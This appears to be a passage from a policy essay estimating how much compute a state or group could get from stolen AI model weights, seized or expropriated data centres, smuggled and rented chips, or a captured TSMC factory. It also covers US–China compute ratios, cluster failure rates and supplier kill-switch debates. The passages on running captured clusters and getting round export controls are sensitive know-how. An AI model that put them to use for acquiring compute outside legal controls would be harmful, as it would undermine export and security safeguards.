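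By March OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3, and runs 200,000 copies of it on 6 per cent of its compute. These are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but they make algorithmic progress only four times faster, because extra programmers bring diminishing returns and other parts of the research limit the pace. Because of the diminishing returns, a thief that can run half as many copies loses much less than half of the benefit from extra programmers. But testing the programmers' ideas takes experiments, which also use compute, and a thief with half the compute can run only about half as many experiments.

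The figure of 200,000 copies running at 30 times human speed is somewhat doubtful. *AI 2027* assumes that Agent-3 costs as much to run as a ten-trillion-parameter model does today. OpenBrain has the equivalent of about four million H100s, so the 6 per cent that runs the copies is 240,000. If all ten trillion parameters were active for every token, then at a utilisation of 0.1 each copy would produce six tokens per second, about the pace of fast speech. To reach 30 times human speed, OpenBrain would need a model that uses a small fraction of its parameters at a time, much higher utilisation, or specialised chips, which appear in the story a few months later.

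### American and Chinese compute

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 5:1 to 16:1, largely because they count different things. Several of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). Because this is a measure of peak speed, it may overstate the usable performance of chips with immature software.

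Counting compute by owner gives one of the widest gaps between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

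Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between this estimate and lower ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Google's five million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world's, so the world total is some 20 million and Chinese companies' declared 5 per cent is about one million. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises the Chinese figure to nearly 1.7 million and lowers the ratio from 14 to 1 to about 8 to 1. That is close to the 7 to 1 that Epoch AI obtained in October 2026 from customs records, which show where chips ended up rather than who owned them. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, also puts American compute at roughly seven times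 China's.

Two estimates from 2025 are lower still. One is from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a dataset of 500 large systems, and the other is from a Federal Reserve analysis of high-end AI compute, cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. China's share has fallen since, which may explain some of the difference. At the other extreme, 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's without defining what it counts. It also estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but this measures new production, not the chips already in use.

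| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
| Chips by final country, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |
| High-end compute, 2025 (Federal Reserve, in Just Security) | 74% | 14% | About 5 to 1 |
| Large systems in a dataset, 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |

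A country's share of the world's AI hardware depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of their computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises Epoch AI's customs data.

What a Chinese agency could do with a stolen model depends on how many chips it could spare, which none of these ratios directly measures. If it diverted 1 per cent of a national stock of two million H100-equivalents, it would have 20,000, enough to run about 400,000 agents under the assumptions of the earlier example. Limited inference compute would not stop China from using a stolen model for espionage, cyber operations or a good deal of research. Chinese companies also rent many chips in foreign data centres, which 80,000 Hours describes as their biggest channel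 for American chips, but keeping stolen weights on a rented server is risky because the host could inspect it or switch it off.

Matching the original owner would be much harder. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind alone. All the AI chips in China therefore have roughly the capacity of one or two leading American laboratories, and most of those chips are already in use for other work.

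### What a hard task costs

The number of agents is a poor guide to results if each one works for most of a day and usually fails. Epoch AI's mathematics tests show how much this can matter. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

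Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the official run, in which five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. All remaining attempts by the five models reached the $300 limit without a verified proof.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various agent setups, and Astra solved three more problems. The successful attempts, including repeat solutions of the same problem, cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Most of that was spent on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. A taker can't know in advance which problems are worth attempting, so it has to pay for the failures too.

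A thief would pay different prices. Epoch AI paid the public price, which includes whatever profit OpenAI makes, while a thief would pay only for chips and power. Lean also adds work. For another Erdős problem, an OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A thief who accepted ordinary written proofs would spend less on inference but would need mathematicians to check them. Some of the problems that Astra failed to solve have since turned out to be solvable. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI.

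Mathematics in Lean is also an unusually convenient case, because a computer can reject wrong answers with almost no human effort. In most work, a person must review the agents' output, and a taker with 200,000 agents could easily generate more than its staff can read.

### From output to results

Companies with lawful access to the best models have the same difficulty. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23 per cent of respondents said that their organisations were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and 39 per cent reported that AI had affected operating profit at all. The survey predates the current models, and many firms had only just begun to use agents, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem. But for most of these organisations, lawful access alone had not produced an identifiable effect on profit.

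In software development, extra output can stall before it becomes useful. Agents may write code quickly, but someone still has to decide what to build, the code has to be reviewed and tested, and there has to be demand for the product. A taker that measured the conversion rate in lines of code would therefore overestimate its gain.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and a new way of running a navy, so few states adopted them successfully. Stealing a model lowers the financial barrier but not the organisational one. An army or ministry still has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide when to trust the output.

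Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that states gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it across many industries, and that being first to invent it matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important parts of chemistry, but the United States spread new machinery more widely and became the leading economic power. A large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers helped it do so, and the process took decades. If Ding is right, stealing the best model would do little for an economy that was still learning to use last year's models. Chinese policy seems to reflect a similar view. In written testimony to the US House select committee on China, Chan describes Chinese policymakers as more focused on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI than on the most general systems, partly because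 China has limited compute.

AI agents might themselves supply the skilled labour that adoption requires. An agent that can rewrite a company's software, train its staff and redesign its procedures would shorten the decades-long adoption that Ding describes. McKinsey's figures for 2025 show no sign of this, but better models might still have that effect.

Neither theory gives much reason to expect that a small, determined group with a narrow aim would fail to use a model it had taken. Ding's theory explains national growth, but a group that wants to break into one network doesn't need to raise productivity. Horowitz's theory suggests that such a group might even have an advantage. He found that suicide bombing, which is cheap but requires an organisation to change, spread mainly among newer militant groups, while older ones such as the Provisional IRA and ETA, the Basque separatist group,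 did not adopt it. A new group built around a stolen model would have no old procedures to give up. It would still need people who could recognise a good answer and act on it, and for some aims, such as making a weapon, it would need physical skills and materials that AI agents could not provide, however many it ran.

An AI laboratory that steals a model to speed up its own research also avoids most of the delay. It has few people to retrain, its work is already digital, and its engineers can test much of the agents' output by running it. But it would need hundreds of thousands of agents, and the chips for their experiments, to match the original owner's research speed. It would therefore run short of compute long before it ran out of uses for the model.

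## From captured chips to a working data centre

A taker that is short of compute can try to take chips as well as weights. An army can occupy a data centre, and a government can expropriate one under its own laws. A taker can also move the chips to its own site, rent time on someone else's chips, or buy smuggled ones. The chips have the same peak speed in every case, but they come with very different amounts of the equipment, software and staff that a data centre needs.

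### A data centre handed over with its owner's help

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leased all of Colossus 1, a competitor's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The owner, SpaceX, was then absorbing Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Both sides wanted the transfer to succeed, so someone who seized a data centre would be unlikely to do better.

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the deal will provide more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), dated 6 May, gives the same number of GPUs, including H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. Epoch AI assumes from the phrase "within the month" that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* cites SpaceX's stock-market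 filing for a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. The lower fees also suggest that the handover took some weeks.

A delay of about a month is short for a cluster of this size, and Anthropic had unusual advantages. The site was already running. Anthropic also ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs before the lease, so it did not have to move its software to an unfamiliar kind of chip.

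Anthropic may even get more from Colossus 1 than its owner, xAI, did. The news site ActuIA reports that xAI had been using its chips at only 11 per cent. If that means the share of peak speed, it is poor for training but ordinary for inference. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has reached 55.2 per cent in training on 12,288 GPUs. If Anthropic got twice xAI's share from the same chips, its conversion rate would be 2.

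SpaceX seems to have had trouble using the site for training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble with communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, from Tom's Hardware, also gives the mixture of chips as a likely reason for the lease. In training, thousands of GPUs work in step on one model, so the faster ones wait for the slower ones. In inference, each server or small group of servers answers its own requests, so mixing chips does much less harm. Anthropic said it would use the site to serve its paying subscribers.

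However, a tenant can lose access to the hardware. HotHardware reports that either party could end the original agreement with 90 days' notice. The terms have since changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing describes two agreements costing about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with no notice possible before January 2027. Musk has also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity (sensemaker, *Anthropic's compute week*), and SpaceX would apparently decide whether that condition had been met.

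### What has to come with the chips

The table compares the routes by what the taker would probably find in place. Smuggled chips and moved chips share a column because both arrive without a data centre.

| | Occupied site | Expropriated site | Moved or smuggled chips | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | On site, but open to war damage | On site | Taker has to build or find them | Host provides them |
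| Network and storage | On site if undamaged | On site | Mostly left behind | Host provides them |
| Firmware and drivers | Installed, but updates may stop | Installed; foreign suppliers may stop updates | Taker has to match them to its own servers | Host maintains them |
| Access credentials | Staff may withhold or destroy them | Government can order the company to hand them over | Taker sets up its own | Host issues them and can revoke them |
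| Spares | Whatever is in the storeroom | Storeroom, then any supplier still willing to sell | Unofficial dealers, or other broken machines | Host stocks them |
| Operators | May flee or refuse to work | Mostly still employed | Taker's own | Host's |

Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 1 can draw 340 MW, or about 1.5 kW for each GPU. Running 100,000 of these GPUs in another building would therefore take about 150 MW, plus power for cooling, and hardly any empty buildings have that much available. Trucks could move the chips in a week or two, but the new site would then need a substation before they could run.

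Training also strains a power grid. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 405B, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes stopped or started together, which could change the site's power demand by tens of megawatts in an instant. An occupier with a damaged grid might have to run fewer chips or run only inference, which should draw power more evenly because the servers do not all pause at once.

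A cluster also depends on its site for cooling. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 Colossus 1 no longer used air-cooled chillers and relied on cooling towers alone. Cooling towers evaporate water, so a broken water main could shut down such a site, just as a power cut could.

The network matters most for training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that fills several buildings. Signals between racks in the same zone take 7 times as long as signals within a rack, those between zones take 15 times as long, and those between buildings take 30 times as long. Meta's engineers therefore keep the GPUs that communicate most within one zone or building. A taker that moved whole racks would preserve the fastest links, but it would have to rebuild the rest and plan its training around the new layout.

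Storage can slow down a cluster even when every chip works. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 chips, which five organisations used to train a Korean model called Solar Open. Tests on two to four servers had shown no problem, but storage slowed the training once 60 servers ran together. The five organisations, which included the storage supplier and Nvidia's Korean branch, had to pool their monitoring data to find the cause. At one point the programs competed so heavily for access to the training data that starting a run took over eight hours. These lawful owners had new equipment and the manufacturers on call, whereas an occupier would have to investigate such a fault without the suppliers, and perhaps without the people who had designed the storage.

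An occupied or expropriated site usually comes with firmware, the software built into devices, and drivers, which let an operating system control them. But both need updates. Salpekar and colleagues blame a growing number of disk failures on a firmware bug that left disks unable to save data. The disk's manufacturer normally has to fix such a bug, and it might refuse to help an occupier. New chips in particular can lack software support. When the Solar Open team started using its B200s, Triton, a common tool for writing GPU programs, did not yet support the version of Nvidia's software that the chips needed.

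Access credentials are the passwords and keys that let administrators control the machines. Without them, an occupier may have to erase the servers and reinstall everything. Most of the chips would probably still be usable, but any encrypted data and the owner's custom software for running the cluster would be lost. A government acting within its own borders can order a company to hand over the credentials, which is one of the biggest advantages of expropriation over conquest.

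How long the cluster lasts depends on spare parts. Lablup and its partners kept three of their 63 servers in reserve. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that 2 to 5 per cent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If half of the failures need the vendor and the vendor refuses, the taker loses 1 to 2.5 per cent of its servers every month. After a year, 74 to 89 per cent of them would still work, and after two years, 54 to 79 per cent. A taker can slow the decline by stripping broken servers for parts.

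A well-automated cluster needs few people day to day. In 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's staff had to intervene substantially only three times, because automatic systems handled the other interruptions. A taker that gets those systems in working order needs fewer operators, but if staff delete the systems before leaving, the taker has to find people who can rebuild them.

Some faults still need an expert. Salpekar and colleagues report 37 interruptions from faulty arithmetic, including errors that corrupt a model without stopping the run. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and each cause took several hours to several days to find. In one case, a group of 32 numbers, out of the model's two trillion, suddenly became enormous. A taker's engineers might not notice such an error until they had wasted weeks of training.

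### Usable compute

The effect of these shortages can be put into one formula:

usable compute = chips × share working × utilisation

The chips are those the taker physically holds. The share working is the fraction of them that the taker can power, cool, connect and keep in repair at a given time. Utilisation is again the fraction of peak speed that the working chips achieve. The result is the number of chips that would do the same work if they ran constantly at full speed.

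Suppose the owner of a cluster has 100,000 chips, keeps 97 per cent of them working, and trains models at a utilisation of 40 per cent. Its usable compute is 100,000 × 0.97 × 0.40 = 38,800 chips. An army then occupies the site, and the fighting destroys 10,000 chips. The army can keep only 70 per cent of the rest running, because power is short and spare parts run out. Its engineers do not know the network, so they reach a utilisation of only 20 per cent. Usable compute is now 90,000 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 12,600 chips, and the conversion rate is 12,600 ÷ 38,800, or about 0.32.

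In this invented example, output falls by about two-thirds, although no single factor falls by more than half. The loss of chips alone would reduce output to 90 per cent of the owner's, which is what an army would expect if it only counted the captured chips. The fall in the share of chips working would alone reduce output to 72 per cent. The fall in utilisation does the most harm, because it alone would halve output. If the army also needed six months to restart the site, it would get about 16 per cent of the owner's output in the first year.

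The factors also affect each other. A taker can raise the share working by keeping doubtful servers in use, but a slow server holds up all the others in a training run and so lowers utilisation. Lablup cites research on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59 per cent of large training jobs had such slow components and took about 35 per cent longer on average. These problems are concentrated in a few machines. Three of the 63 servers that Lablup studied accounted for over half of the times operators left a server out of a run. A taker has to rediscover which servers the owner's operators had learned to leave out.

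### How often large clusters fail

The formula treats two clusters of 50,000 chips as equal to one of 100,000. This overstates the larger cluster's capacity for training, because in ordinary training a single GPU failure stops the whole run and sends it back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in progress.

Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of them. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 30 minutes.

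Figures from 2026 are similar but vary widely. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a run on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that rate would mean an interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. But they give an interval of only 18 minutes for clusters of that size. Either the largest clusters are less reliable per chip, or the two counts include different things. *MCCL* (2026) considers only the links between servers and switches. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose one in less than half an hour.

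The reported number of failures depends heavily on what the operator counts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that a ByteDance system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or one every three or four minutes. The system still spent 97 per cent of that time on useful training. A high failure rate therefore wastes little training time if recovery is fast enough.

If failures come F minutes apart and each stops training for R minutes, the share of time left for training is (F − R)/F. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery at 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after much work to shorten it. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute recovery leaves 8/18, or 44 per cent, of the time for training. Their new method restarts only the affected part of the cluster while the rest continues, which reduces the stall to three minutes and raises the share to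 80 per cent.

A taker would probably recover much more slowly than Meta. Meta's engineers keep spare GPUs ready because getting replacements from the company's own cloud can take up to five minutes. Even after rewriting the communication software, they need about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000 GPUs. On the smaller cluster that Lablup studied, the median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. That cluster could tolerate these delays because it had 17 recorded failures in 55 days, but a bigger one would fail too often to do so.

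The table applies Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs, in proportion, to smaller training runs. It gives the share of time left for useful work.

| GPUs in one run | Time between failures | 10 minutes lost each time | 1 hour lost | 3.3 hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 hours | 99% | 97% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 94% | 67% | None |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% | None | None |

"None" is a slight exaggeration, because real failures come at irregular intervals and a slow operator would sometimes get a long gap between them. But an occupier that recovered from failures by hand could not expect to train one model on all of a captured 100,000-GPU cluster. It would do better to divide the chips into smaller groups, each training a smaller model or testing an idea.

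Server failures disrupt inference far less than training. A failed server interrupts only its own conversations, or those on the few servers that share a copy of the model with it. At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, an operator who needed a full day to fix each one would have about 0.2 per cent of the servers out of action. A taker's conversion rate from the same cluster could therefore be quite good for running a finished model but close to zero for training a new one at full scale. An actor that holds stolen weights is well placed to use a captured data centre, because it already has a model to run and doesn't need the whole cluster to work as one machine.

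### Smuggled and rented chips in China

China provides the best evidence on the two routes that involve no seizure, because export controls have pushed its companies towards both. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027.

American prosecutors have charged senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a claim by a senator's office that at least eight Chinese networks have each made deals worth over $100 million. 80,000 Hours describes another case in which smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

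The Super Micro case involved complete servers, which take far less work to put into use than loose chips. A server already includes memory, cooling parts and the fast links between its own GPUs, so a buyer with a suitable building needs only to supply power and connect the servers to each other.

Smuggled hardware can evidently be made to work. A report by the US House select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had developed its model with Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee was campaigning for tighter controls, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But DeepSeek is close to an ideal user of smuggled chips, because it has skilled operators who already know Nvidia's software. A buyer without such staff would get less from the same chips.

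Keeping smuggled chips in repair should be harder than starting them, because a buyer can hardly send them back to Nvidia. If 1 to 2.5 per cent of the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025 developed a fault each month that the vendor would normally handle, somebody else would have to repair 6,600 to 16,500 of them a month. This calculation extrapolates a long way from IBM's experience, but it suggests that independent repairers would have plenty of work and that the smuggled stock would shrink noticeably without them.

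Chinese companies have also bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, according to 80,000 Hours. The cards are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. They generally lack the fast links of data-centre chips, so they suit inference on smaller models better than large training runs.

Renting avoids most of these problems because the host keeps the data centre running. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. The host already had power, a network and operators in place, and the main delay was moving the data.

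A tenant who trains a model this way keeps the weights after the lease ends, so losing access only stops further work. Renting for inference is different because the output stops on the day the host closes the account.

The rental route has become narrower, however. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department rule against remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell no more than 49 per cent of their services to Chinese customers under new contracts. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Controls on physical shipments can also work. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

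Beijing has restricted its own supply too. It told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington approved sales, and it has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Both measures were meant to help domestic chip makers. They show that a state may give up usable compute now to depend less on a foreign supplier later.

### What a supplier can withhold or switch off

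A chip maker can refuse to supply spare parts, repairs, software updates and advice to anyone who seizes its chips. This doesn't stop chips that already work, but the share still working falls over months as parts wear out. Utilisation also falls if whoever holds the chips wants to run new models that need newer software. A cloud host can cut off its tenants much faster, by revoking their credentials.

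Switching off a chip in somebody else's building would require a mechanism in the chip or its firmware that stops it from running without permission. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, originally wanted such a mechanism. Reuters reported that he planned a bill under which regulators would require chip tracking and stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

The bill that Congress has since taken up, the Chip Security Act, is much weaker. Under a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, the act cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Leaving out such a requirement is sensible, because a remote off switch in every advanced chip would be an attractive target for hackers, and foreign customers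 might refuse to buy chips that Washington could turn off.

The duty to know where the chips are remains. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows this to be done through inspections, company statements or location signals. With location signals, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip cannot be more than about 150 kilometres away. The Center for AI Safety says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

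Nvidia objected publicly through its industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in March 2026 called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, so this is one congressman's account of a conversation. Nvidia's later conduct supports his account, though. On 30 November the company announced that foreign neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than half the number in Colossus 1.

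Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's chips but would not let the company disable a stolen one. According to TecnoAndroid, a program on each server collects read-only data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the parts are genuine. The program helps honest customers show inspectors where their chips are. If a taker's servers stopped reporting, Nvidia would have a reason to investigate, but the chips would keep working.

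The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last congressional leader whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The two measures are aimed at chip smuggling and rental.

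Location tracking would do little against someone who seizes a whole data centre. The chips in an occupied or expropriated building are still where the export licence requires them to be, and their location does not show who controls them. The supplier would learn of the seizure from the news, and could then only cut off parts and updates and wait for the machines to wear out.

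## From a captured chip factory to new chips

Seized chips break down and go out of date, so anyone who seizes them and wants compute for many years needs a source of new ones. The most discussed target is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs. TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"* reports that in June 2022 a senior Chinese government economist said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia.

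Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued the following month that force would not work because an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. Central News Agency's *TSMC 'non-operable' if China invades Taiwan* (2022) describes the CNN interview in which he said this, which aired on 31 July. DatacenterDynamics quotes him as saying that the factories depend on a "real-time connection" with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis. Liu had an obvious interest in persuading Beijing of this, but an occupier would indeed have to replace a long list of imports before it could make any chips.

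### From wafer to finished AI chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design a chip with specialised software. TSMC then makes the chip on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern on to it. Other machines etch material away along the pattern, deposit a new layer and inspect the result, then the cycle repeats for the next layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an OECD finding that making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

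The light's wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines commonly use light of 193 nanometres, and immersion models put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to focus it more tightly. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for sale. Each costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*.

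An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Packaging joins the processor and the stacks into one unit. TSMC does much of this work itself, using a technique called CoWoS. The table shows the main foreign suppliers at each stage, as Marciniak lists them.

| Stage | What happens | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | Nvidia and AMD (designs); Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens (software) |
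| Lithography | Light prints each pattern | ASML (machines, parts, updates and service engineers); JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu (photoresist) |
| Etching, deposition, inspection | Machines cut, add and check layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron (machines, parts and engineers); Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products (gases) |
| Memory | Stacked chips hold data close to the processor | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron |
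| Packaging | The processor and memory become one unit | Ibiden and Shinko Electric (the base that the chips sit on) |

With this many steps, small errors compound. Suppose each of 1,000 steps spoils one chip in 10,000. About 90 per cent of the chips then survive the whole process (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If an inexperienced crew with worn parts spoils one in 1,000 at each step, 37 per cent survive. If it spoils one in 200, fewer than 1 per cent survive. Real steps vary in difficulty and don't fail independently, but a captured factory could run every machine and still produce mostly scrap.

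The scarcest component then limits the number of finished chips:

finished chips = the smallest of (good processors, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packages)

Suppose TSMC used to finish 100,000 AI chips a month, each with eight memory stacks. Each month, an occupier gets the factories to make 40,000 good processors and the packaging plants to handle 60,000 units, but can find only 40,000 memory stacks. It can finish 40,000 ÷ 8 = 5,000 chips a month, so the conversion rate is 0.05. Doubling the supply of memory would double the output, but making more processors would not increase it.

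The example is invented, but memory could well be the limit. Two of the three main suppliers are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American and has memory plants in Taiwan, but an occupier would have the same trouble running those as running TSMC's. The obvious substitute would be ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main producer of working memory, but its stacks would have to fit the captured designs and packaging lines. An occupier could also use the processors in phones or ordinary servers, which do not need stacked memory, but the factory would then be supplying those devices instead of AI systems.

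### How production would stop

Fighting could halt production even if no shell hit a factory. A power cut can ruin the wafers in the machines, and broken air filters let in dust that spoils the next ones. The defenders might also destroy the factories. American military academics proposed this in early 2022 to make Taiwan "unwantable" to China, and eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC ‘not operable’, says chairman* reports that they called it the "broken nest" strategy. Taiwanese engineers could leave or refuse to work, and the foreign suppliers would surely bring their service staff home.

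If the factories survived intact, they would next run short of supplies. The historian Chris Miller told Fortune (2023) that every chip factory in Taiwan needs regular deliveries of spare parts, gases and chemicals from abroad. Stocks would keep a factory running only until the first essential item ran out. China makes some of these materials and could send them, but replacements have to meet the same purity standard, and chipmakers usually take a long time to approve a new supplier.

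ASML may also be able to switch off its machines remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that both ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the version in TechCentral (2024), ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability, and American officials had raised the danger of an attack with both the Dutch and the Taiwanese. Another part of the report, carried by Bangkok Post, says that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML can force a shut-off as part of these. ASML declined to comment on the story to TNW (2024).

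The evidence for a specific switch is thin, since it all comes from anonymous sources in one news report. It is quite plausible that ASML could shut its machines down remotely, because it writes and updates the software that controls them. A switch would stop the machines at once, but they would fail anyway over the following weeks and months if ASML stopped sending parts, engineers and updates. An occupied factory might lose its outside connection before anybody sent the shut-off command, but it would then also lose updates and remote diagnosis. The reports concern EUV machines, so TSMC's older production lines might be unaffected.

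Liu's claim therefore looks right for the first months of an occupation and for the newest chips. But "not operable" is too strong as a permanent verdict, because the listed imports are all man-made, and a large industrial state could replace some of them given enough years.

### Denying chips to others and gaining them

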